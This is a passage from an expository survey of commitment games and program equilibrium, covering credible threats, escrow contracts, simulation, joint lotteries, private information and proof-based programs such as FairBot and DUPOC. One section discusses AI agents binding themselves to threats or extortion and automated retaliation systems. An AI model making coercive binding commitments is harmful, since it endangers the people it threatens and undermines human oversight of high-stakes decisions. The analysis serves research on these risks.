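One objection is that nobody would carry out an attack that hurts themselves, so the other player should ignore the threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which player 2 can keep a coin or give it to player 1. Player 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation. If player 1 plans to do so unless player 2 gives up the coin, player 2's best reply is to give it up, and the plans form a Nash equilibrium. But once player 2 has kept the coin, player 1 has nothing to gain from annihilation.

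Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never expect to reach. Under this requirement, player 2 keeps the coin in the coin game.

The threat to attack would fail this test if Row's owner could read Column's text before choosing an action. Against "always defect", Row gets −1 from attacking and 1 from defecting, so it would defect. Column would then get 1 instead of the 0 it gets from being exploited. In the original game, Row's threat to defect would pass the test, but its promise to cooperate 40% of the time would fail.

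Subgame perfection can be too strict when players have limited computing power. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) describes a game in which player 1 picks a secret number and sends it in a scrambled form that is practically impossible to reverse. Player 2 wins by naming the number. Subgame perfection would require player 2 to name it correctly after every possible message, which no efficient program can do. But player 2's failure isn't a threat to player 1, because player 1 benefits from it.

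They therefore propose a weaker requirement, the threat-free Nash equilibrium. A player faces an empty threat if they could gain by departing from their strategy, provided the other player then responds rationally. A rational response must be free of later empty threats, so the definition works backwards from the last move.

A variant of the number game shows what this excludes. If both players send 0, each gets 2, and if only one does, each gets −2. If neither does, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Suppose both choose at random among the other numbers, so that player 1 almost always wins. Player 1 avoids sending 0 because player 2 plans not to answer with 0. But if player 1 did send 0, player 2 would get 2 by answering with 0 and −2 otherwise, so player 1 should send 0 despite the threat.

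The standard reply to the objection is that players make no further choices after submitting their code. The only subgame is the whole game, so every program equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007), in *Commitment and Extortion*, show how much depends on this timing:

| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

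If Row moves first and Column then chooses freely, Column will pick left either way, so Row picks top and both get 2. Suppose instead that Column commits beforehand to playing right after top and left after bottom. Row then gets 0 from top or 1 from bottom, so Row picks bottom and Column gets 3. The threat to play right works only because Column commits to it before Row moves. Harrenstein and colleagues say that being unable to reprogram a software agent during play can serve as such a commitment. In their view, a threat that would harm the threatener need not be less credible, because a successful threat is never carried out.

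This reply is convincing only if the other side can verify the code and the owner cannot override it. Gradwohl and colleagues also assume that players choose their machines before play and cannot change them, but they still exclude empty threats. In their protocols, players exchange messages without reading each other's code, so nobody can check that the other machine will carry out a threat. If Row's owner had a switch that could stop an attack, Column would have good reason to expect the owner to use it.

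Without binding code, punishments usually have to be more limited. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) constructs equilibria of repeated games in which the players punish a deviator for a set number of rounds and then return to normal play. A longer punishment could become an empty threat. *Credible equilibrium* (2022) proposes a stricter test, under which a punishment is not credible if it leaves the punisher worse off than in an equivalent situation without punishment. People are less calculating than the players in these models. In *Credible Threats* (2025), an experiment on bargaining, communicating a threat made costly punishment more common and deterred others from exploiting their position.

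### Who commits first

Landis and Schwartzbach study absolute commitments, which are irrevocable and can depend on what other players have committed to. Their main example is smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain outside their creators' control. If player 1 in the coin game can deploy a contract that triggers annihilation unless player 2 gives up the coin, player 2 gives it up. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players make such commitments one after another, in any order.

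They test two published designs for escrow contracts, which hold a buyer's payment until delivery, and only one turns out to be resilient. In the vulnerable design, the buyer and seller both put down deposits, and the contract can check whether the seller sent the right item. Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20:

- In an honest sale, the buyer gains 100 − 60 = 40.
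- If the buyer falsely disputes delivery, the buyer keeps the item but loses the deposit, and gains 20.
- If the seller sends the wrong item, the buyer disputes delivery, gets the money back and gains 0.

A seller who commits first can threaten to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to a false dispute. The buyer complies because doing so gives them a payoff of 20 instead of 0. The seller earns no more than in an honest sale, so the attack relies on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that an indifferent player will choose to harm the other.

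The attack also needs a buyer who can make commitments. A buyer who can't will decide whether to dispute after the item has arrived, when the seller can no longer respond. The seller's contract only has to check whether the buyer deployed the specified text, as an exact-match program would, so it doesn't have to analyse the buyer's contract.

The resilient design leaves disputes to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute could then cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to provoke one.

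With three players, the order of commitments can decide whether a threat works. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, player 1 goes left, which lets player 3 choose between outcomes W and X, or right, which lets player 2 choose between Y and Z. These numbers rank the outcomes for each player, with 4 the best:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W (player 3 chooses) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
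| X (player 3 chooses) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Y (player 2 chooses) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Z (player 2 chooses) | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, the players reach Y. If player 1 commits before player 2 does, player 1 can threaten to go left unless player 2 commits to Z. Going left would lead to X, player 2's worst outcome, so player 2 complies.

Player 3 dislikes Z and can prevent it by committing, before both of the others, to choose W if player 1 makes the threat. Player 2 prefers W to Z and would then refuse. Player 1 would get W instead of Y, so it does better not to threaten. This defence fails if player 3 commits last, because player 3 would rather choose X once player 2 has refused, so player 2 can't count on getting W. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that if some group of players can upset a game with their commitments, letting one more player commit after them never makes the game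 resilient.

Harrenstein and colleagues find that in two-player games, a player who can make conditional commitments never does worse by committing first. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces a fixed choice first loses, but one who commits to the winning reply to each choice is guaranteed to win. With three players, committing first can leave a player worse off. In one example, two allies with identical payoffs get 2 each if one commits first and the other last, but only 1 each if they swap places.

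Letting both players commit doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) study pairs of players who can each rule out some of their own actions before choosing. These commitments can support a wide range of outcomes, typically inefficient ones.

### When reading the other player makes things worse

Being able to read another player can also backfire without any threats. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's action in advance. It assumes that this player, the simulator, always plays a best response and so never carries out a threat that would lower its own payoff.

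Simulation helps when lack of trust is the only obstacle. For example, Alice could let a company's AI system invest her $100,000, which would earn her and the company $25,000 each, but the company might instruct the system to steal the money. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and see what it will do, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

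In another game, easy simulation hurts both players. Two people can start a business together that earns them 100 each. The second then protects their share with a four-letter password. The first could try to guess it, but has only a 1 in 456,976 chance of success and faces jail after a wrong guess. Without simulation, they start the business and the first person doesn't try to steal. When simulation is easy, the first person could simulate the second to learn the password and take the money, so the second refuses to start the business.

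Simulation can even harm only the player who uses it:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the players choose down and left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player can simulate for free, there is a second equilibrium in which the column player chooses right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with up. The row player then gets only 1, because simulation lets the column player commit to right.

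Zero-sum games are simpler because simulation can only help the simulator and hurt the other player. In general, though, Kovařík and colleagues show that it is computationally hard to tell whether simulation will create an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one.

### AI agents that can make threats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use". An AI agent that can bind itself to cooperate may also be able to bind itself to harm someone who refuses a demand. Credible promises can make extortion more effective too, since ransomware victims have more reason to pay if the attackers can guarantee to restore their data. The paper also warns that coercion could become easier and more widespread if AI systems get better at hacking and defences don't keep up.

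The game with attacks supports this concern and shows how defences could help. If a defence raised an attack victim's payoff from −3 to just above 0, Row could no longer enforce payoffs of 5 for itself and 0 for Column, because Column would rather accept the attack than comply.

The equilibrium calculations leave out the danger of carrying out a threat by mistake. Hammond and colleagues discuss the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. Automation made retaliation more credible but left little chance to stop it after a false alarm. They also describe an American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. These cases show the dangers of automated force, but neither involves an AI agent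 extorting anyone, and Hammond and colleagues note that agents able to make binding commitments were not yet widespread.

They recommend restricting the kinds of commitments AI systems can make, keeping humans involved in high-stakes decisions, and developing commitments that agents can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. In the running game, letting owners override their programs would weaken Row's threat to attack, since Row's owner would want to cancel an attack that lowered Row's own payoff. But it would also weaken the promise behind mutual cooperation, because an owner who saw that the other program was about to cooperate would want to defect.

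## Adjusting the calculation for joint lotteries, computing costs and private information

The calculations so far assume that each program makes its own random draws, that running a program does not reduce its owner's payoff, and that both owners know all the payoffs. Relaxing any of these assumptions changes which outcomes threats can enforce.

### Joint lotteries

Kalai and colleagues study commitment devices, which include programs, agents, lawyers, contracts and advertisements. In their model, each player chooses from a set of devices, and each pair of devices determines the players' actions. A device responds to the other player's device, not to the resulting action.

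This rule avoids the contradiction that arises when the two shops promise to undercut each other by $50. Each advertisement becomes a posted price plus a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both shops post $500 and promise to charge $50 less than the other's posted price, both charge $450.

A player can also stay uncommitted. The other player's device can then respond to the lack of commitment but not to the action chosen. In one example, a divorcing couple plays a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always defect, while flexible lawyers cooperate only with other flexible lawyers. With the payoffs from the running example, a spouse who hires a flexible lawyer gets 3 against another flexible lawyer, 5 against an unrepresented cooperator and 1 against anyone else. No other choice does better against any of these opponents, so both spouses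 can hire flexible lawyers in equilibrium even though hiring one is optional.

Lotteries become important in a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting guarantees a player at least 2, and the other player can limit them to 2 by fighting back, so the punishment level is 2. As in the market-entry game, the players can get 5 each only by tossing a fair coin, here to decide who fights and who relinquishes. If they randomise independently, their highest equal payoff is 3.125 each, which they get by each fighting with probability 5/8.

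The devices have to enforce the result of the coin toss as well as produce it. Without a commitment, a player who lost the toss would fight, because fighting gives them 2 and relinquishing gives them 0.

Each device in Kalai and colleagues' construction has three parts: a description of the agreed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If Row submits 0.3 and Column 0.9, the sum is 1.2 and the result is 0.2. For a fair toss, Row fights and Column relinquishes if the result is below 0.5; otherwise they swap roles. If the descriptions differ, both devices play their fallback actions.

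This is a jointly controlled lottery: either player can make it fair by choosing their own number at random. If the numbers from 0 to 1 are arranged around a circle, Column's random number is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. Adding Row's number only rotates the result, which is still equally likely to fall anywhere, so Row can't improve the odds by picking a particular number. If Row changes the description of the lottery instead, Column's device fights and Row gets at most 2, less than the average of 5 from complying.

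The loser of the toss gets 0, which is less than the punishment level. The equilibrium still holds because the players choose their devices before they know the result and can't withdraw afterwards. The lottery only has to give each player at least 2 on average.

Kalai and colleagues describe a joint lottery for two people who both want an item that they can't divide. Each signs a contract and encloses the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, so that neither sees the other's number before choosing their own. Under the contract, the first person gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they differ. The players can also do this in the open if each submits a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, only the person who built the number knows how many prime factors it has, and they can prove it later by revealing the factors.

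Some punishments also have to be unpredictable. Kalai and colleagues add two ways of fighting to the previous game. One player, the trend setter, wants the two styles to differ, while the other, the copier, wants them to match:

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
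| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The copier can limit the trend setter's payoff to 2 by picking a style at random. But if the trend setter's device could read that the copier's fallback action was style A, it could play style B and the trend setter would get 3. A target that gave the trend setter 2.5 would then no longer be enforceable.

The devices in this model can't randomize when they punish, because every pair of devices must produce definite actions. Instead, the owner draws the punishment at random beforehand and stores the result as the device's fallback action. Kalai and colleagues keep the fallback action secret by excluding any device that could react to the other device's fallback action. Tennenholtz's programs don't need this restriction, because they make their random draws only when they run.

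Joint lotteries make more outcomes enforceable, including more unequal ones. In fight-or-relinquish, if the players randomise independently and Column gets 2, Row can get at most 4.5, which happens when Row fights three quarters of the time and Column half the time. With a joint lottery that lets Row win 80% of the time, the same threat can enforce an outcome where Row gets 8 and Column still gets 2. Joint lotteries don't change the enforceable region in the running game.

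Lotteries don't change the punishment level in games with two players, but they can lower it in games with three or more, because punishers such as the two lovers can use a joint lottery to coordinate. This works only if the deviator's device can't read their random numbers.

### Computing costs

Fortnow's model allows arbitrary programs but discounts payoffs for running time. A player whose program runs for *t* steps gets the base-game payoff multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a value of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps would reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps by about 63%. A player whose program never produces an action gets 0. Base-game payoffs can't be negative, so no player can avoid a loss by using a program that runs forever.

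In the running game, mutual cooperation earns 3δᵗ if the programs take *t* steps to compare their texts. A program that defects immediately earns about 1. With Fortnow's value of δ, cooperation remains worthwhile until the comparison takes about 1.1 trillion steps.

Fortnow's equilibrium programs also use a joint lottery, but they punish in a new way:

1. Each program contains a random string of binary digits and checks whether the other program is the expected one, apart from its string.
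2. If it is, the programs combine their strings into one random number and use it to select the agreed actions.
3. If it isn't, the program runs the other program, waits for its action, and then plays whatever hurts its owner most.

A deviator might submit a program that never stops. The punishing program would then wait forever, and its owner would get 0, but so would the deviator.

Seeing the deviator's action first can make punishment harsher. In the game with two fighting styles, the copier's program can run the trend setter's program and match its style every time. The trend setter then gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if the copier chose at random. In general, Fortnow's programs can hold player *i* to

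max over *i*'s actions of [min over the other player's actions of *u*ᵢ].

The order of moves matters. Player *i* chooses an action first, and the other player replies to it. Fortnow calls this the pure-strategy level, because neither player can conceal an action by randomizing.

This depends on Fortnow's requirement that programs be deterministic, although owners can choose between them at random. If the trend setter tosses a coin before submitting a program, the result is already in the code, and the copier's program can find it by running that code. A program that tossed the coin while it ran could still secure an average payoff of 2, as Tennenholtz's programs can. The harsher punishment therefore comes from both the ban on tossing coins at run time and the copier's ability to simulate the other program.

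In the game with two fighting styles, the lower punishment level lets the players enforce an outcome of nearly 9 for one and 1 for the other, compared with a limit of 8 and 2 before. The running game and fight-or-relinquish are unaffected, because their best punishments, defecting and fighting respectively, are the same whatever the deviator does.

A program that responds to its opponent's action can also create a threat where no fixed punishment would work. In Fortnow's Largest Integer game, two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100. If the numbers are equal, each player gets $50. The ordinary game has no equilibrium, because a player can always gain by naming a large enough number. Comparing the programs' source code doesn't help if the punishment is a number fixed in advance. Each of Fortnow's programs names 1 if it recognises the other. Otherwise, it runs the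 other program and names a number one higher. A deviator gets nothing, so both players comply and get almost $50.

Computing costs weaken threats that only just make it worthwhile to comply. For example, the threat that gives Row 13/3 in the running game leaves Column with exactly 1. If comparing texts lowers Column's payoff even slightly, Column prefers to defect immediately. Row therefore has to offer Column slightly more than 1 to offset the computing cost of complying.

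Sometimes no such offer is possible. Fortnow gives this example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If computing were free, programs could enforce payoffs of 1 for the row player and 3 for the column player. For instance, the row player could go up two thirds of the time while the column player chose right, and threaten to go down if the column player deviated. But the row player can get 1 immediately by going up, and can never get more than 1, so any time spent reading the other program is a loss that no agreement can make up for. If the row player's program doesn't read the other one, it can't punish a deviation, and the column player does better by choosing left. Fortnow's theorem excludes cases like this by requiring that each player be able to get more than their punishment level.

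Some agreements would also take too much computation to carry out. Fortnow imagines a chess game that pays 100 for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Unless someone finds a fast method for perfect play, searching the whole game would leave even the winner with less than the 1 they could get by resigning immediately.

### Private information

Owners may know things about themselves that affect the payoffs, such as how strong they are or how much they value a prize. Game theorists call a player's private information their type. In a Bayesian game, each player knows their own type and the probabilities of the others' types.

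Commitments can help players share this information when their interests agree. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each would know if the treasure were where they live. They can dig it up only if they both go to the right place, and they can't talk beforehand. Without commitments, they succeed at most two thirds of the time.

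With devices, the players can always succeed, because each player's choice of device reveals whether that player knows the treasure is at home. A player who knows this chooses a "stubborn" device, which stays there. Otherwise, the player chooses a "flexible" device, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if it is flexible too.

When interests conflict, players may want to mislead each other. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends the folk theorem to players who commit after learning their own types but not the others'. Conditional commitments can then enforce exactly the payoffs that meet three conditions:

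- They are feasible, meaning that some rule for choosing actions based on the players' types produces them.
- They are interim individually rational. Every type of every player expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. The punishers don't know the deviator's type, so a single punishment has to deter every type.
- They are incentive compatible, meaning that no type can gain by pretending to be another.

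DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, remove the third condition by letting devices disclose their owners' types. The disclosure must be verifiable, so a player can withhold their type but can't show a false one. Players must also be able to reveal their exact type, and the devices must share a source of random numbers. Under these assumptions, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational.

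The devices work much like exact-match programs. Each one discloses its owner's type only to the agreed devices. If all the devices match, the players learn one another's types and play the agreed actions. If one player submits something else, the other devices still disclose their owners' types to one another, but not to the deviator, and use that information to punish the deviator.

An example of two countries disputing a territory shows why conditional disclosure can be necessary. Country 1 offers to divide the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong, but country 1 doesn't. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 could separately attack one of these places, but would lose more by choosing the wrong one than it would gain by choosing the right one. Inspectors who came to assess country 2's army would also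 discover the weak point.

An earlier version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), works out the result in symbols. For example, suppose the territory is worth 1, war lowers each country's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 has a 25% chance of being strong. A weak country 2 wins a war 30% of the time and a strong one 70% of the time. If country 1 finds the weak point, it can launch an attack that raises its payoff by 0.2 and lowers country 2's by 0.2. Attacking the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.3.

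A weak country 2 expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war, and a strong one expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If country 1 offers 0.6, both types accept and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, only the weak type accepts. Country 1 then keeps 0.8 against the weak type and gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war against the strong type, for an average of 0.65. Since this is more than 0.4, country 1 makes the low offer and risks a war.

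A strong country 2 could try to avoid the war by admitting inspectors. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, but it would also attack the weak point, leaving country 2 with 0.4. Country 2 does better by keeping the inspectors out and fighting.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2's device admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning a war, and to leaving the weak point alone. The results for a strong country 2 are:

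| What country 2 can disclose | Result | Payoffs (country 1, country 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | War | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Everything, without conditions | It discloses nothing, and there is war | 0.2, 0.6 |
| Its strength but not its weak point | It accepts 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Everything, on the conditions above | It accepts 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Forges's devices couldn't enforce the last agreement because they can't verify types, so a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.3. The third row shows that conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing its weak point, it would have no reason to stay silent when strong, and country 1 could conclude from silence that it was weak.

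The peaceful agreement still depends on a threat. Country 1 averages 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.6 under it, which is less than the 0.65 it would get by making the low offer to an uncommitted opponent. But country 2 can submit a device that rejects every offer if country 1 submits a different device. Country 1 would then always have to fight and would average 0.5.

This threat works only if country 2 keeps its weak point secret from a deviator. If country 1 could learn the location and then break the agreement, it would average 0.5 from war and gain another 0.2 from the attack, for a total of 0.7, so it would deviate. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore criticise Peters and Szentes's contracts for disclosing types unconditionally, which leaves punishers open to exploitation and reduces the range of enforceable payoffs.

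Conditional disclosure can also prevent wasteful competition. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's second example, two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids. Each firm's private value for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium without disclosure, a firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a net gain of 0.32. If the devices disclose the values to each other, they can let the firm with the higher value win with a tiny bid while the other bids nothing. The same firm then expects a net gain of nearly 0.64. Without verification, the firm with the lower value would exaggerate it.

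When a program implements this, anyone who reads its code might find the private information there, a problem that abstract devices don't have. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy's code separate from the private information. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what the commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

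They also design a program that doesn't require identical texts. It runs the other programs to check that they disclose their owners' types and play the agreed actions. To stop the programs from running each other forever, it occasionally cooperates without completing the checks, using shared randomness so that all copies do so together. A deviator can exploit this, but if the highest possible payoff is 1 and the chance of skipping the checks at each stage is 1%, it can gain at most (0.99)⁻² − 1, or about 0.02.

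Punishers who don't know a deviator's type can't tailor the punishment to it. However, a deviator who doesn't know the punishers' types is easier to punish, and conditional disclosure preserves this advantage while making more agreements possible.

Celik and Peters (2014), in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, examine what players can still achieve if they can't commit to punishments. In their model, a disagreement voids all the contracts, and everyone then does what is best for themselves. For example, a firm can't threaten to cut its price to zero if another firm refuses to join a cartel. But the contracts players offer can still reveal information, which can make refusing less attractive.

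In their example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each knows only its own costs. Each thinks the other is equally likely to have high or low costs. Suppose firm 1's costs are high. Firm 1 earns 100 if they fail to agree. If firm 2's offer reveals its costs and its beliefs about firm 1 stay the same, firm 1 earns 144 against a high-cost rival and about 53.8 against a low-cost one, for an average of 98.9. Firm 1 therefore loses about 1% by refusing to agree, even though firm 2 has made no threat. A low-cost firm 2 benefits from being recognised, because firm 1 produces less and firm 2 can produce more.

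## Writing the threat as a search for proofs

An exact-match program compares the other program's text rather than its behaviour, so it punishes an extra space as severely as a defection. A proof-based program instead searches for a formal proof of what the other program will do and acts on the result.

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. The usual axioms are those of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. It can express statements about programs by referring to the numbers that encode their text, called Gödel codes. No algorithm can work out what every possible program will do, but a proof-based program doesn't need one, because it punishes if its search finds no proof.

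### Defecting unless there is a proof of cooperation

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the simplest program of this kind FairBot. It cooperates if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. They call it DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation":

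```
DUPOC(k), given the other program's text:
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
    the other program cooperates with DUPOC(k):
        play C
    else:
        play D
```

No opponent can exploit DUPOC. It plays C only if it has found a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the other program cooperates. Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, so whenever DUPOC plays C, the other program does too. DUPOC's owner therefore never gets 0 in the running game, whatever the opponent or the value of *k*.

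DUPOC defects against "always defect", because the statement that this opponent cooperates is false and so has no proof. It cooperates with "always cooperate" if *k* is large enough for the short proof to fit. If *k* is 10, no proof fits, and DUPOC defects even against "always cooperate".

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other for large *k*, but this outcome is harder to predict. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, which looks like an endless regress that would exhaust both searches. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95% predicted defection.

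### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ φ for "the axioms prove φ", and □φ for the arithmetical sentence meaning "φ has a proof". Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□φ → φ), then ⊢ φ.

In words, if the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", they also prove φ itself.

By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove □φ → φ only if it can already prove φ, even though everything it proves is true. For example, if it proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, it therefore can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable, so it can't prove its own consistency. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

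Now suppose Row and Column each submit a FairBot with no length limit, but word them differently. Let *A* be the statement that Row's program cooperates and *B* the statement that Column's program cooperates. The argument that Barasz and colleagues give has five steps:

1. Row's program cooperates if *B* has a proof, so □*B* → *A*.
2. Column's program cooperates if *A* has a proof, so □*A* → *B*.
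3. Suppose "*A* and *B*" has a proof. Then *A* has a proof and *B* has a proof, so by steps 1 and 2 both programs cooperate. In symbols, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the two texts and on basic facts about proofs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove the result of step 3. By Löb's theorem, it also proves "*A* and *B*".
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

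Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the first proof that FairBot cooperates with itself.

Step 4 doesn't show where the finite proof comes from. The proof of Löb's theorem builds it from a sentence that refers to itself, using much the same method as Peters and Szentes's self-recognising contracts. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then both programs cooperate."

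1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Peano Arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Putting Ψ together with the fact that Ψ is provable gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate makes them cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.
3. The conclusion of step 2 is Ψ itself. Steps 1 and 2 are therefore a proof of Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, it follows from step 2 that both programs cooperate.

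Each program searches for a proof of cooperation and cooperates if it finds one, but neither searches for a proof of defection. This asymmetry leads to mutual cooperation, although without this argument mutual defection might seem to fit the two texts equally well.

In the running game, two FairBots form a program equilibrium in which each owner gets 3. If Column submits a different program and Row's FairBot still cooperates, that program must also cooperate, so Column still gets 3. If Row's FairBot defects, Column gets at most 1.

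Critch (2016) argues in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that no program can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting against a FairBot that cooperates. Row's program therefore loses nothing by cooperating once it has proved that Column's program will cooperate. If it were written to defect at that point, its source code would be different, and Column's FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates.

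FairBot also solves the problem of the extra space, because two FairBots can cooperate even if they differ in layout, programming language or axioms. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot whose axioms include the statement "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" still cooperates with one whose axioms include the statement that it is consistent. However, the FairBot with the false axiom loses the guarantee against exploitation, which depends on sound axioms.

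### What a length limit changes

A search without a limit never ends if there is no proof to find. A limit of *k* characters makes the program halt, but the proof of cooperation might then be too long for the programs to find. Step 1 of the proof of Löb's theorem involves checking a proof of Ψ in Peano Arithmetic, and writing out that check takes space.

Critch proved a version of the theorem for limited proofs. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*. The bounded theorem is:

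If ⊢ for all *k* > *k*₁, □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then for some *k*₂, ⊢ for all *k* > *k*₂, *p*(*k*).

Here a proof of *p*(*k*) with length at most *f*(*k*) is enough to make *p*(*k*) true. If checking a proof takes space proportional to its length, *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For DUPOC, *p*(*k*) is "DUPOC(*k*) cooperates with its copy" and *f*(*k*) is *k*, which grows much faster than the logarithm.

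The logarithm appears because a single general proof covers all large values of *k*. Applying that proof to a particular value mainly requires writing the value down, and the number of digits in *k* grows with its logarithm. Raising *k* from a million to a trillion multiplies the search limit by a million but adds only six digits to *k*. The proof is therefore certain to fit within the limit once *k* is large enough.

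Critch also extends the result to programs that differ. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it can prove the other's cooperation within a limit that increases with the other program's length. Any two fair programs cooperate once both their limits are large enough, even if the limits are unequal.

The theorem doesn't specify how large *k* must be. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for DUPOC as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest *k* at which two given programs cooperate. While checking this problem, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded theorem. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

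Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a bounded version for a fully specified proof system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work needed to check a proof grows in proportion to its length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough. The argument only requires checking proofs whose length grows like a power of the logarithm of *k*, and even the sixteenth power of that length is far below *k* once *k* is large enough.

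### Punishment that fulfils itself

A small change to DUPOC's wording reverses the result. CUPOD, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", searches for a proof that the other program defects. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues compare it with several similar programs:

| Program | Searches for a proof that | If it finds one | If it doesn't | Two copies, large *k* |
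|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | the other cooperates | C | D | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | the other defects | D | C | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | if this program cooperates, so does the other | C | D | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | if this program cooperates, the other defects | D | C | Both defect |

Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when *k* is large, so each owner gets 1 instead of 3. This happens even though CUPOD looks kinder than DUPOC. It cooperates by default, and it never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that the other program defects. But if there is a proof within the length limit that CUPOD defects against its copy, both copies find it and defect. Because this conditional holds, the bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that they do defect for large *k*.

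Each program in this pair defects only to punish the other's defection, which is itself a punishment. The prediction of defection is correct only because both programs act on it. The result isn't an equilibrium, since either owner could submit "always cooperate" instead. CUPOD would then find no proof of defection and would cooperate, and both owners would get 3.

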